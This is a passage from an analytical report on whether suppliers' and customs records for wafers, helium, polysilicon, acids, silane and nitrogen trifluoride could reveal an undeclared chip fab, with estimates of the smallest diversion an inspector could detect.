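Many more lawful fabs are on the way. In its mid-year forecast, SEMI expected sales of wafer-fab equipment to rise from $116.9 billion in 2025 to $143.9 billion in 2026, "a significant upward revision" from the forecast at the end of 2025. The $27 billion increase is more than even an expensive fab costs. In its December 2026 report, SEMI said third-quarter billings for chipmaking equipment of all kinds were 45 percent higher than a year earlier.

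SEMI's two series of wafer totals can differ by more than the reference fab would use. Its forecasts count only polished wafers and epitaxial wafers, which have an extra layer of silicon grown on top, while its year-end totals seem to count more types. For 2022, the forecast series gives 14,565 MSI and the year-end series gives 14,713. The difference of 148 MSI is about what 11 reference fabs would use. An inspector who compared a figure from one series with a figure from the other could mistake the difference in coverage for a large diversion.

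### The 2026 helium disruption

Supply shocks can upset a baseline within days, as happened recently with helium. Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from chips during manufacturing, and Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found no cost-effective replacement. A hidden fab would therefore need it too, so helium might seem worth tracking despite such shocks.

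Most helium goes to users other than chipmakers, including hospitals with MRI scanners. Chipmaking accounts for about 21 percent of the world's supply, according to TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market Set to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026). The US Geological Survey, or USGS (2025), estimates that the world produced 180 million cubic meters in 2024. At that share, chipmakers would use about 38 million cubic meters a year.

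There is no good public figure for how much helium an advanced fab uses. If helium use scaled with wafer area, the reference fab would use about 38,000 cubic meters a year. Advanced wafers go through more steps than average, so a more cautious guess is five times as much, or about 190,000 cubic meters. That would be 0.5 percent of the helium chipmakers use and 0.1 percent of all helium use.

Iranian drones and missiles struck Qatar's Ras Laffan industrial site on February 28, 2026, and its operator stopped production two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatar had produced 63 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, a third of the world's output (Aris 2026, *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*), so the shutdown removed about 5.2 million cubic meters a month. Even at the higher guess for the reference fab's helium use, the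 helium lost in one month would have supplied the fab for 27 years.

Buyers then had to change suppliers. Taiwan's chipmakers had bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July, the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang 2026).

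In 2026, an inspector who flagged every large order from a new supplier would have flagged lawful chipmakers all over East Asia, though the rule would have been sensible before the war. The trade figures Wang and Hsiao use also group helium with other gases, so an inspector relying on those figures could not be sure how much of any change was due to helium.

Governments also made the records harder to interpret. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). China followed with a temporary export ban on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. Helium that stays in the country where it was produced does not appear in customs records. China produced only about 3 million cubic meters in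 2024, according to the USGS figures, but that would be enough for about 15 reference fabs.

Helium stocks also made purchases differ from use. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said early in the crisis that it had enough helium in stock. A company with stocks can buy less than it uses for a while, then buy more when supplies return. An inspector would see an unexplained shortfall followed by an unexplained surplus, even though nobody had diverted anything.

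With a 2 percent forecast error, the formula gives a smallest detectable diversion from chipmakers' helium of roughly 2.2 million cubic meters a year, enough for 12 reference fabs at the higher rate of use. If the disruption raised the error to 10 percent, which seems modest when a third of the supply is lost, the smallest detectable diversion would rise to roughly 11 million cubic meters a year, enough for 58 reference fabs.

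A shortage might still help an inspector, because a supplier that has to ration helium has a reason to ask what each customer needs, and a customer with no visible factory might have trouble answering. Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted how much it would sell. The US government also added helium to its list of critical materials in October, which St. John says will bring closer monitoring. But the useful information would be in the supplier's list of customers, and an inspector looking only at total helium sales would have learned less in 2026 than in 2025.

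### Why most alarms would be false

Examining each buyer separately, rather than total demand, makes a diversion a much larger share of the purchases being examined, but it also means running the test many more times.

Suppose that 1,000 companies buy an input and one of them is diverting it. The inspector tests each company once a year, with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent detection rate as before. On average, the 999 honest companies will set off about 50 false alarms a year, and the diverting company will set off 0.9 real ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the alarms will therefore be real.

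The test's false-alarm rate is the share of honest companies it flags, which is 5 percent. This is easy to confuse with the share of flagged companies that are honest, which is more than 98 percent because honest companies far outnumber cheats. Only one in a thousand of the companies tested is a cheat, a proportion statisticians call the base rate.

How much this matters depends on what an alarm leads to. Fifty surprise inspections of innocent companies a year would be expensive and probably cause diplomatic trouble, while fifty requests for delivery receipts would be manageable. If the first alarm led only to a second test with the same error rates, and the errors in the two tests were unrelated, about 2.5 honest companies would fail both. The chance that a company failing both was diverting would rise to about one in four. The second test would need to rely on different evidence, though,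 because a chipmaker innocently building up its stocks could look suspicious in both its wafer purchases and its acid purchases.

The inspector could also set a stricter alarm. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent, which raises the z value from 1.64 to 3.12. With a 2 percent forecast error, the smallest detectable diversion would then be 8.8 percent of the buyer's demand, up from 5.9 percent. That is a fairly small loss of sensitivity for removing nearly all the false alarms. The true loss is likely to be larger, because the calculation assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve, and wars and export bans cause large errors more often than the curve predicts.

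### The level at which demand is measured

No realistic improvement in forecasting would let an inspector detect one reference fab's wafer use in the world's total wafer purchases. It could be quite visible in a single company's purchases if all the diverted wafers came from that company. The table shows how the diversion share changes with the level at which the inspector measures demand. The last column gives the largest forecast error at which the inspector could still detect the diversion 90 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

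| Demand measured | Wafer use per year (MSI) | Diversion share | Largest usable forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world, 2025 | 12,973 | 0.1% | 0.035% |
| A company with TSMC's 2024 capacity | 1,750 | 0.75% | 0.26% |
| A country with 5% of world demand | 650 | 2% | 0.7% |
| A buyer that starts 100,000 wafers a month | 131 | 10% | 3.4% |
| A buyer that starts 30,000 wafers a month | 39 | 33% | 11% |

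With a 2 percent forecast error, a buyer would have to start about 170,000 wafers a month to hide the reference fab's supply. Most sites are far smaller. If the 404 facilities and lines in SEMI's database had used every wafer shipped in 2025, they would have averaged about 24,000 wafers a month each, and the reference fab's supply would have been about 40 percent of that average.

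## Solar cells: large volumes at lower purity

Solar manufacturers need about forty times as much purified silicon as chipmakers do. Both industries start with chunks of polysilicon, which wafer makers melt to grow crystals. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade group, forecast 2025 demand of 1,379,400 tons for solar-grade polysilicon and 33,500 tons for electronic-grade, the purer kind used in chips.

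In 1995, chipmakers took 90 percent of the world's polysilicon, and solar firms made do with the chip industry's scrap, according to *Polysilicon Uses* (Bernreuter, 2020). By 2014, solar firms were taking 90 percent.

### How much silicon the reference fab needs

The reference fab's 120,000 wafers weigh about 15 tons, but making them takes more silicon than that. Wafer makers cut the ends off each crystal, discard the silicon left in the crucible, grind the crystal's sides, and lose more silicon to sawing and polishing.

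Industry totals allow a rough estimate of these losses combined. Dividing the 33,500 tons by the 12,973 MSI of wafers shipped in 2025 gives 0.28 kg of polysilicon per 300 mm wafer, a little over twice the finished wafer's weight. The reference fab would therefore need about 34 tons a year, or 42 tons with its test wafers. The true figure may be lower, because some electronic-grade polysilicon goes into machine parts.

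A diversion of 34 tons would equal 0.1 percent of electronic-grade demand and 0.0025 percent of solar-grade demand. The industry also has far more silicon than it can sell. Chinese producers had capacity of about 3.25 million tons a year by the end of 2024, when stocks were 400,000 tons, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025). EnergyTrend (2026) put stocks at around 520,000 tons in July 2026. Bernreuter Research's *Weak demand still weighed on polysilicon makers' results in Q2* reports that one Chinese producer, Daqo, added 67,405 tons to its stock in the first half of that year.

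Two counts of China's polysilicon production in the first half of 2026 differ by 3,600 tons, which is more than the reference fab would use. SMM's *2026 H1 Polysilicon Market Analysis and Outlook* (2026) gives 534,400 tons, while the Chinese solar industry's association gives 538,000, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA*.

| Polysilicon | Tons | Years of supply for the reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| China's yearly capacity, end of 2024 | 3,250,000 | 96,000 |
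| World solar-grade demand, 2025 forecast | 1,379,400 | 41,000 |
| Stocks, July 2026 | 520,000 | 15,000 |
| Stocks, end of 2024 | 400,000 | 12,000 |
| Growth in Daqo's stock, first half of 2026 | 67,405 | 2,000 |
| World electronic-grade demand, 2025 forecast | 33,500 | 1,000 |
| Gap between two counts of China's output, first half of 2026 | 3,600 | 100 |

With a 2 percent forecast error, the smallest diversion an inspector could detect in solar-grade polysilicon demand would be about 81,000 tons, enough for some 2,400 reference fabs. Monitoring total polysilicon sales therefore would not reveal a single undeclared fab. It may also be unnecessary, because a chip fab uses finished wafers rather than polysilicon.

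### Purifying the silicon

To make polysilicon, most producers react crude silicon with hydrogen chloride to form trichlorosilane, a liquid that they purify by distillation. They then pass its vapor over silicon rods heated to about 1,100 °C, so that pure silicon builds up on them, and break the rods into chunks.

*Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study for the German producer Wacker, compares the impurity limits for the two grades. China's national standard divides electronic-grade polysilicon into four classes, and the table shows the strictest and the loosest.

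| Impurity | Electronic grade, strictest class | Electronic grade, loosest class | Solar grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, such as phosphorus (atoms per cm³) | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Acceptors, such as boron (atoms per cm³) | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Metals inside the silicon (parts per billion) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Metals on the surface (parts per billion) | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

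Donors and acceptors, together called dopants, are elements that change how well silicon conducts. Wafer makers add them in exact amounts, so they want to start with silicon that contains almost none.

Sellers usually express silicon purity as a number of nines. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives at least eleven nines (99.999999999 percent) for chips and six to ten for solar cells. Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* explains that these figures count only dopants, not metals, carbon or oxygen. Wacker's best measured material has nine dopant atoms per trillion, or about eleven nines. *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material* (Rubin, 2025) gives twelve nines for chips, which is therefore too high.

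Solar-grade and electronic-grade silicon are closer in some respects than their nines of purity suggest. The solar limits on metals are tighter than those for the loosest electronic class. Makers of a common type of chip wafer also deliberately add around 10¹⁵ boron atoms per cubic centimeter, several times the total dopant concentration that the solar limits allow. For logic chips, wafer makers often deposit a layer of silicon from purified gas on top of the wafer, and the transistors sit in that layer. Leading-edge fabs would still reject wafers made from ordinary solar silicon, but an undeclared fab with no other choice might use them and accept a lower yield.

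Making the purer grade takes more time and a different plant. Brailovsky and colleagues say that producers distill the trichlorosilane five times instead of three and grow the rods at about 1 mm an hour, while solar producers can reach 1.9 mm. Producers of the purer grade also use smaller reactors and etch the chunks more thoroughly, for example with nitric and hydrofluoric acid. Production takes 92 to 124 kWh per kilogram, compared with 60 to 71 for solar-grade. At that rate, 34 tons would take 3 to 4 GWh, about 1 percent of what the reference fab would use, so electricity use would not reveal the purification.

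Even experienced producers can fail to make electronic-grade polysilicon. The Japanese firm Tokuyama, a long-standing supplier, built a 6,200-ton plant in Malaysia to make it. The plant never met the specification and sat idle until its next owner, the South Korean firm OCI, refitted it, according to Bernreuter Research's *OCI to expand Malaysian polysilicon plant capacity by 10,000 tons* (2018).

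### From crystal to finished wafer

A wafer maker melts the polysilicon, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls it upward, so that the melt freezes onto it as a single crystal. This purifies the silicon further, because most metals stay behind in the melt. Most of the boron ends up in the crystal, which is one reason to start with silicon that contains little of it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association describes a crystal for 300 mm wafers as about 7 feet long and 600 pounds. The customer's chip process determines how well the crystal must conduct and how much oxygen it may contain, so the wafer maker needs the specification before growing it. The maker then grinds the crystal round, checks its alignment with X-rays, slices it with diamond saws and rounds the edges of each slice. A laser marks each wafer with its own identifier. Etching and several rounds of polishing remove the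 saw damage and leave a mirror finish. Finally, the maker cleans and inspects each wafer and seals it for a particular customer.

Solar wafers go through much less processing than chip wafers. They are square or nearly so, typically 182 to 210 mm on a side and about 0.13 mm thick, while a 300 mm chip wafer is almost 0.8 mm thick. Solar makers leave the surface rough so that it reflects less light. A finished solar wafer is too small and too thin to be turned into a 300 mm chip wafer.

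Silicon crystals for solar cells and chips are more alike than the wafers made from them. A solar wafer 210 mm on a side measures 297 mm from corner to corner, so solar firms already pull crystals nearly wide enough for 300 mm chip wafers. However, they pull them faster, tolerate flaws that would ruin a processor, and do not need the polishing and inspection lines that chip wafers require.

Diverting polysilicon therefore helps an undeclared fab only if it also has an undeclared source of finished 300 mm wafers. The wafer plant could be small, since the fab's 34 tons of polysilicon would make about 125 crystals a year, or one every three days. But it would be a second hidden plant for inspectors to find, and it would need a cleanroom, polishers and measuring tools. The Semiconductor Industry Association says wafer makers use much of the same expensive equipment as chipmakers.

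A state with its own wafer industry might not need a hidden wafer plant, since it could divert finished wafers from a declared one. The six largest producers have 92 percent of the world wafer market. Rubin gives one Chinese firm, National Silicon Industry Group, about 12 percent, but the listed shares add up to 107 percent, so at least one is too high. Even 4 percent of the wafer area shipped in 2025 would supply about 40 reference fabs. The useful records for detecting such diversion are those of the wafer maker's deliveries and the identifiers on its wafers.

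Customs records would help less. The Semiconductor Industry Association points out that the United States uses one customs code for both grades of polysilicon and another for both crystals and wafers. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives Into the United States* (2026) also sets a single minimum import price for polysilicon, $21 a kilogram, from December 4, 2026. Chinese solar-grade polysilicon was selling for under $4.50 a kilogram in mid-2025, so the rule makes a low price less useful as a sign of the lower grade. Governments can separate the grades, as China has done since 2014 by charging duties on American and South Korean polysilicon only if it is solar-grade (Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

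### Acids and gases

Solar makers also buy acids and gases that a chip fab needs. Unlike polysilicon, these can be used directly in a fab if they are pure enough. The table below lists the main ones. Chamber-cleaning gases matter more for displays. The last column is a rough guide, since specifications vary between suppliers and customers.

| Chemical | Use in solar cells | Use in advanced chips | Gap between the usual grades |
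|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrofluoric acid | Strips the glass that doping leaves behind | Strips oxide and cleans wafers | Large |
| Nitric acid | Etches silicon, mixed with hydrofluoric acid | Some etching and cleaning | Large |
| Silane | Deposits silicon and silicon nitride | Deposits the same materials | Small |
| Ammonia | Supplies the nitrogen in silicon nitride | The same | Moderate |
| Phosphorus and boron compounds | Dope whole wafers in furnaces | Dope small areas, mostly from different compounds | Moderate, with little overlap |
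| Trimethylaluminum | Deposits aluminum oxide on cell surfaces | Deposits very thin insulating films | Moderate |

Solar demand is so large because the cells cover so much area. Chinese factories made 260.7 GW of cells in the first half of 2026, according to TaiyangNews. At 250 watts per square meter, typical of current cells, that pace would produce about 2.1 billion square meters in a full year. The reference fab's wafers cover about 8,500 square meters a year. If the fab used 2,500 times as much of a chemical per square meter as solar makers do, its total use would still be only about 1 percent of theirs.

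Dissolving a layer of glass 0.1 micrometers thick takes at least 0.44 grams of hydrofluoric acid per square meter, or about 920 tons a year for China's solar cells. Actual use is far higher, because factories replace the acid long before it is used up. At an assumed 20 to 100 grams per square meter, they would use 42,000 to 210,000 tons a year. The reference fab's 180 tons of solution contain 88 tons of pure acid, which would be between 0.04 and 0.2 percent of that total. If the fab's own use were at the top of its range, the share could reach 0.7 percent.

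The reference fab's silane use would be an even smaller share of solar demand. Coating both sides of a solar cell with 80 nm of silicon nitride takes at least 0.3 grams of silane per square meter, or about 620 tons a year across the industry. If only a fifth of the gas ends up in the coating, solar makers would need about 3,100 tons. An advanced wafer would need about 4 grams, assuming it receives 3 micrometers of such film in total and only a tenth of the gas ends up in the film. The fab would then use half a ton a year, or less than 0.02 percent of solar demand. Even if this estimate were ten times too low, the share would be under 0.2 percent.

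Polysilicon producers handle far more silane than cell makers buy. Brailovsky and colleagues report that 15 percent of solar-grade polysilicon in 2024 came from fluidized-bed reactors, which grow silicon as small granules and generally use silane. Producing 15 percent of 2025 demand this way would take more than 200,000 tons of silane. Most of it never appears in sales records because the plants make and use it on site.

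Trimethylaluminum is more specialized, but solar makers still dominate demand. Coating every solar cell with 5 nm of aluminum oxide takes at least 44 tons of the compound a year. If each advanced wafer received 10 nm in total and 99 percent of the compound were wasted, the reference fab would use 36 kg a year, less than 0.1 percent of the solar figure.

### What a purity grade means

SEMI also writes standards for the chemicals that chipmakers buy. Suppliers commonly quote five grades for liquids, based on how much of each trace metal is allowed. Grade 1 allows roughly 100 parts per billion, and each further grade allows about a tenth as much, down to 0.01 parts per billion for Grade 5. The exact limits depend on the chemical, and the higher grades also limit particles. Solar makers can generally use Grade 1, while leading-edge fabs want Grade 4 or 5 for most steps. An acid pure enough for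 a solar plant may therefore contain at least a thousand times as much metal as a leading-edge fab would accept.

Gases have separate specifications, and suppliers usually label them by the number of nines in their purity percentage. The label can mislead because the harm depends on the impurity. A trace of nitrogen in silane may be harmless, while the same amount of water vapor reacts with the silane and forms particles. Solar-grade silane is often close to what chipmakers buy, partly because producers must purify it anyway to make good polysilicon from it. Of the chemicals in the table, silane is probably the one whose grade helps an inspector least.

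To upgrade an acid, a supplier has to purify and filter it again in equipment that adds no metal, measure metals at parts per trillion, and keep the acid clean in storage and delivery. Batches that fail go to less demanding customers or to waste. Chipmakers usually test a new supplier's product for months before relying on it, which is one reason South Korean firms worried when Japan tightened controls on hydrogen fluoride in 2019. The work is difficult, but the reference fab would need only about half a ton of hydrofluoric acid solution a day, so an inspector looking for a large purification plant might miss the small one supplying it.

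A fab could also use dirtier chemicals and accept a lower yield. With the yield formula used earlier, a 60 percent yield on H100-sized dies means about 0.063 defects per square centimeter. If impure chemicals doubled that, the yield would fall to 36 percent, and the fab would need 1.7 times as many wafers to make the same number of chips. A state that wants a few hundred thousand processors might accept this. But contamination can do more harm than adding scattered defects, because metal in a shared bath can ruin every wafer that passes through it.

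Solar demand therefore provides good cover for diverted silane but much weaker cover for acid. Counting only sales of Grade 4 and 5 acid excludes most solar demand. A violator could avoid that count by buying solar-grade acid and purifying it, but would then also have to hide the purification plant.

Trade disputes are making some of these purchases harder to track through customs records, which do not cover domestic sales. Chipmakers use dichlorosilane, a gas that also circulates in polysilicon plants as a by-product, to deposit films. In September 2026, China put provisional duties of up to 99.2 percent on Japanese dichlorosilane, and Li (2026), in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, expects Chinese fabs to buy more from domestic producers.

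### Solar companies moving into electronic grade

Low prices have given solar polysilicon producers a reason to try making the purer electronic grade. *Leading polysilicon producers eyeing new opportunities as low prices persist* (Xiao, May 2024) reported that the Chinese market leader Tongwei could make 1,000 tons of it a year. Daqo had started a line of the same size, the first part of a planned 21,000 tons. A subsidiary of GCL, another large solar supplier, planned a 5,000-ton line and a plant to make 1,500 tons of specialty gases for electronics a year.

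Sources disagree on how far they have got. An unnamed executive told Xiao that the switch suits only a few companies, since the two businesses differ in equipment, cleanliness and how they deal with customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in August 2025 that Chinese producers still lacked the equipment and know-how to make electronic-grade polysilicon at scale. But GCL's subsidiary, Xinhua, now sells polysilicon for 300 mm wafers and applied for a stock-market listing in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The first IPO application of the Year of the Horse has arrived* (2026). Its customers include TCL Zhonghuan, which is better known for solar wafers. A country making chips in secret would need only a little of this output, since a single 1,000-ton line could supply 29 reference fabs.

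Some companies have long made both solar-grade and electronic-grade polysilicon. Brailovsky and colleagues estimate that in 2024 electronic-grade polysilicon made up 13,000 of Wacker's 65,550 tons and 11,500 of the 29,000 tons at Hemlock, its main American competitor. Both depend on solar customers to keep their plants busy enough to be profitable. The locations of electronic-grade lines and the number of companies running them are now changing.

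A site that makes both solar-grade and electronic-grade polysilicon is harder to inspect than one that makes only one of them. The two lines can share feedstock, staff and delivery trucks, and polysilicon that fails the electronic specification can lawfully go to solar customers. The electronic-grade line therefore normally makes more than it sells as electronic-grade. An inspector would need test results and delivery records for each batch, because the site's total output would not show where each grade went.

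Polysilicon can even change grade after it leaves the country where it was made. OCI and Tokuyama are building an electronic-grade polysilicon plant in Malaysia that will make 8,000 tons a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *OCI Holdings and Tokuyama to Build Joint Semiconductor-Grade Polysilicon Plant in Malaysia*. PVTIME's *Tokuyama and OCI Launch 10,000MT Polysilicon Plant in Malaysian Sarawak* places it in the same industrial park as OCI's 35,000-ton polysilicon plant. KED Global's *OCI to jointly produce polysilicon for chips with Japanese company* describes a plan in which the new plant makes a semi-finished product and OCI finishes it at Gunsan in South Korea. An inspector would need records from both countries to follow that polysilicon to a wafer maker.

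## Flat-panel displays: the same gases and etchants in bulk

Display makers work much more like chipmakers than solar firms do, because a display is covered in transistors. A 4K television has about 25 million colored dots, each with at least one transistor.

### Making a display

The backplane is the sheet of glass that carries the transistors. The largest plants make backplanes on sheets 2.94 by 3.37 meters, or nearly 10 square meters, then cut each sheet into several television panels.

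An ordinary liquid-crystal display (LCD) needs four or five rounds of patterning. The maker first sputters metal onto the glass by knocking atoms off a metal plate, called a target. Photoresist, light and an acid bath then turn the metal film into wires. Next, a deposition chamber lays down silicon nitride (from silane and ammonia), a film of silicon (from silane), and a thinner film of silicon doped with phosphorus. A second round of patterning cuts the silicon into millions of small islands, often with a plasma of sulfur hexafluoride or chlorine. The remaining rounds add more wires, a protective coat of silicon nitride and transparent electrodes.

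The finest features on a television backplane are 2 to 4 microns wide, about a hundred times as wide as the finest lines on a 7 nm chip. But a plant that starts 120,000 of the largest sheets a month processes about 39,000 square meters of glass a day, more than four times the total area of the wafers the reference fab processes in a year.

### Cleaning the chambers

Deposition coats the walls of the chamber as well as the glass, and a thick coating sheds particles that ruin transistors. Display makers and chipmakers both remove the coating with nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃). UC Irvine's *The missing greenhouse gas* describes how a microwave discharge or plasma frees fluorine atoms from the NF₃ to clean the chamber. The fluorine turns the silicon on the walls into another gas, which a pump removes.

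The grade of NF₃ does little to show whether a buyer makes displays or chips. The Chinese state-owned producer Peric sells NF₃ to TSMC, Micron and SMIC and to the display makers LG Display, BOE and CSOT, according to Peric Special Gases' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Chipmakers outside mainland China use Peric's NF₃ in 3 nm production and are testing it at 2 nm. Peric delivers its gases in cylinders and tankers. If a trailer carries about 5 tons, the reference fab's 120 tons a year would take two trailers a month, which is routine for a display plant.

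### How much the world uses

The public figures for world NF₃ use are weak. In a report on Peric, the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities (2023) cites the consultancy TECHCET's estimate of 46,000 tons in 2023 and its forecast of 64,000 tons in 2025. SEMI's *Electronic Specialty Gases Report* (2026), which costs $18,000 and covers 71 gases by region, may have better figures. SEMI calculates demand partly from forecasts of wafer starts, so an undeclared fab's wafers would presumably be missing from that part of its model. An inspector could therefore compare the model's demand with what suppliers actually shipped.

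Atmospheric measurements provide a rough check on the TECHCET figures. *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* (2024) combined readings from eight stations with a model of how winds carry the gas. It estimated world emissions at 3,380 tons in 2021, with a standard deviation of 610 tons, and found that they had been growing by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, emissions in 2023 would have been about 4,100 tons, or 9 percent of TECHCET's figure for NF3 use. *Nitrogen trifluoride in the global atmosphere* (Weiss, Mühle and colleagues, 2008) estimated that 16 percent of output escaped when the industry was much smaller, based on emissions of 620 tons and a poorly known output of 4,000 tons. A fall from 16 to 9 percent is plausible, because newer cleaning methods let less gas escape.

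The emissions also suggest a low estimate of NF₃ use. If every machine had released 20 percent of its NF₃, as older cleaning methods do, and no equipment had destroyed any of it afterward, 3,380 tons of emissions would mean about 17,000 tons of use. The reference fab would account for 0.7 percent of that. Accounting for leaks from the plants that make the gas would lower the estimate, and accounting for abatement would raise it.

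Atmospheric measurements could not reveal the fab. The 2021 estimate of China's NF₃ emissions is 1,530 tons, with a standard deviation of 200. Even if the fab used 600 tons, the top of its range, and released a fifth of it with no abatement, it would emit only 120 tons, less than that standard deviation. Official inventories would not reveal it either. IGDP's *F Gases Reduction Efforts and Perspectives in China* (2024), by a Chinese climate think tank, says that China's latest national inventory, for 2018, did not include NF₃. Japan reports its emissions each year, but the atmospheric study's estimates are higher.

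### How much of it goes to displays

Based on spending and revenue figures, a reasonable range for the display share of NF₃ is 20 to 40 percent. In 2021, chips accounted for 43 percent of Chinese spending on specialty gases for electronics, displays for 21 percent and solar cells for 6 percent, according to Zheshang Securities. The display share of NF₃ is probably higher than 21 percent, since display makers buy few of the other specialty gases. At Peric, which mainly sold NF₃ and tungsten hexafluoride, 42 percent of revenue that year came from displays and 45 percent from chips.

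That share may be shrinking. Chips brought in about 70 percent of Peric's revenue by the first half of 2025, according to a China Post Securities (2025) note on the company. Displays were part of the roughly 16 percent left after chips and Peric's other chemicals. Peric had deliberately moved toward more profitable customers, so its display share may have fallen faster than the world's.

Solar is probably a minor user of NF₃, but its demand is harder to estimate. An older Scientific American article quotes a rule of thumb of one ton of NF₃ per megawatt of thin-film solar capacity, which no longer works because most cells today are crystalline silicon. Applied to the 260.7 GW of cells that Chinese factories made in the first half of 2026, the rule would give 260,700 tons in six months, several times the world's yearly use.

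### The diversion share for nitrogen trifluoride

The reference fab's 120 tons would be 0.26 percent of world use in 2023. With a 2 percent forecast error, an inspector looking at the world total could detect only diversions of about 2,700 tons or more, enough for 22 reference fabs.

Display demand is concentrated in a few places. Counterpoint Research's *China's Share in Global Display Capacity to Reach 75% in 2028* puts China's share of global display capacity in 2023 at 68 percent, Taiwan's at 19 percent, South Korea's at 9 percent and Japan's at 4 percent. The table is based on the assumption that NF₃ use follows capacity.

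The Chinese totals allow a rough estimate of a single plant's NF₃ use. Zheshang Securities puts China's 2023 NF₃ demand at 22,000 tons and its panel area at 112 million square meters. If displays used 20 to 40 percent of the gas, they used about 40 to 80 grams per square meter. The reference fab would use 14 kilograms per square meter of wafer because it deposits far more layers. A display plant that starts 120,000 of the largest sheets a month would use 570 to 1,140 tons a year. As with wafers, the last column gives the largest forecast error that would still let an inspector detect the diversion.

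| Demand measured | NF₃ per year (tons) | Diversion share | Largest usable forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world, all industries | 46,000 | 0.26% | 0.09% |
| Displays worldwide | 9,200–18,400 | 0.7–1.3% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Displays in China | 6,300–12,500 | 1–2% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Displays in Taiwan | 1,700–3,500 | 3–7% | 1.2–2.4% |
| Displays in South Korea | 830–1,660 | 7–14% | 2.5–5% |
| Displays in Japan | 370–740 | 16–33% | 6–11% |
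| One large television-panel plant | 570–1,140 | 11–21% | 4–7% |

The fab might use anywhere from 60 to 600 tons of NF₃, so these shares could be half as large or five times as large. At 600 tons, it would use at least half as much as the television-panel plant, and that much extra NF₃ would be very hard to miss in the plant's orders.

Display demand can hide diverted material much better in China than elsewhere, and the gap is growing. Counterpoint Research expects China's share of display capacity to reach 75 percent by 2028 and Japan's to fall to 1 percent. If the world's display makers still used the same amount of NF₃ in total, Japan's would use 90 to 180 tons a year by then, about as much as the reference fab. Chipmakers in all four places also use NF₃, so total demand in each is larger than display demand alone.

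The display maker Tianma spent 76 million yuan with Peric in 2025, according to Peric's accounts. Peric's revenue from all specialty gases, divided by the amount of NF₃ it sold, comes to 182 yuan per kilogram. The average NF₃ price must be lower, because that revenue includes other gases. If Tianma bought only NF₃ and paid no more than the average price, it received at least 420 tons. The reference fab would use at most 29 percent of that amount, though Tianma has several plants and probably other suppliers.

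### What suppliers' records would show

A few producers dominate the NF₃ trade. South Korea's SK Specialty is the largest seller, according to Asia Business Daily's *Han & Company Completes Acquisition of SK Specialty*. SK Group's undated company page, *SK Ecoplant materials*, claims more than 40 percent of the world market. Peric sold 10,579 tons in 2025, about a sixth of TECHCET's forecast for world demand that year. Together, SK Specialty's and Peric's sales records might cover more than half of the world's NF₃.

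Those records would often not identify the plant that uses the gas. Traders accounted for a third of Peric's revenue in 2025, and most of its foreign customers buy through them. Peric also withholds the name of its largest customer from its annual report as a trade secret. An inspector would need the traders' records too, and the right to see customers' names.

Even complete production figures may not balance. Peric made 11,055 tons of NF₃ in 2025, sold 10,579 and added about 136 to its stock. The remaining 340 tons would supply the reference fab for nearly three years. Peric could have used them lawfully, since NF₃ is one of its raw materials and its predecessor pioneered a way to make tungsten hexafluoride from it. However, making all of Peric's 1,308 tons of tungsten hexafluoride that way would take about 620 tons of NF₃, more than the remaining 340. Peric therefore either makes some of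 its tungsten hexafluoride another way or uses some NF₃ before counting it as output.

Spare capacity also makes supply data less informative. China could make 47,000 tons of nitrogen trifluoride a year by November 2025, about a third more than a year before, according to Mysteel's *China nitrogen trifluoride capacity rises 32% YoY by Nov* (2025). Peric's output was only 60 percent of its year-end capacity, partly because one plant had just opened. A supplier with that much spare capacity could serve a new customer without running short for its others. China also exported 552 tons in September 2025, about 200 more than in September 2024, and that increase alone is more than the reference fab would use in a year.

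### When plants change their cleaning gas

A display plant can stop buying NF₃ without making fewer displays by using fluorine instead. Some plants make their own fluorine by passing an electric current through hydrogen fluoride. According to Scientific American, Samsung, LG and Toshiba Matsushita Display have installed fluorine generators made by Linde at some of their display and chip plants. The generators avoid the use of NF₃, a powerful greenhouse gas, but cost more up front.

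Fluorine makes up 80 percent of the weight of NF₃. If the television-panel plant in the table switched completely from NF₃ to fluorine, and fluorine cleaned just as efficiently, its NF₃ purchases would fall by 570 to 1,140 tons a year, as much as five to ten reference fabs would use. The plant would buy 480 to 960 tons of hydrogen fluoride a year instead. If its fluorine generators later broke down, its NF₃ orders would rise by the same amount that they had fallen, and an inspector who did not know about the generators might mistake the increase for diversion.

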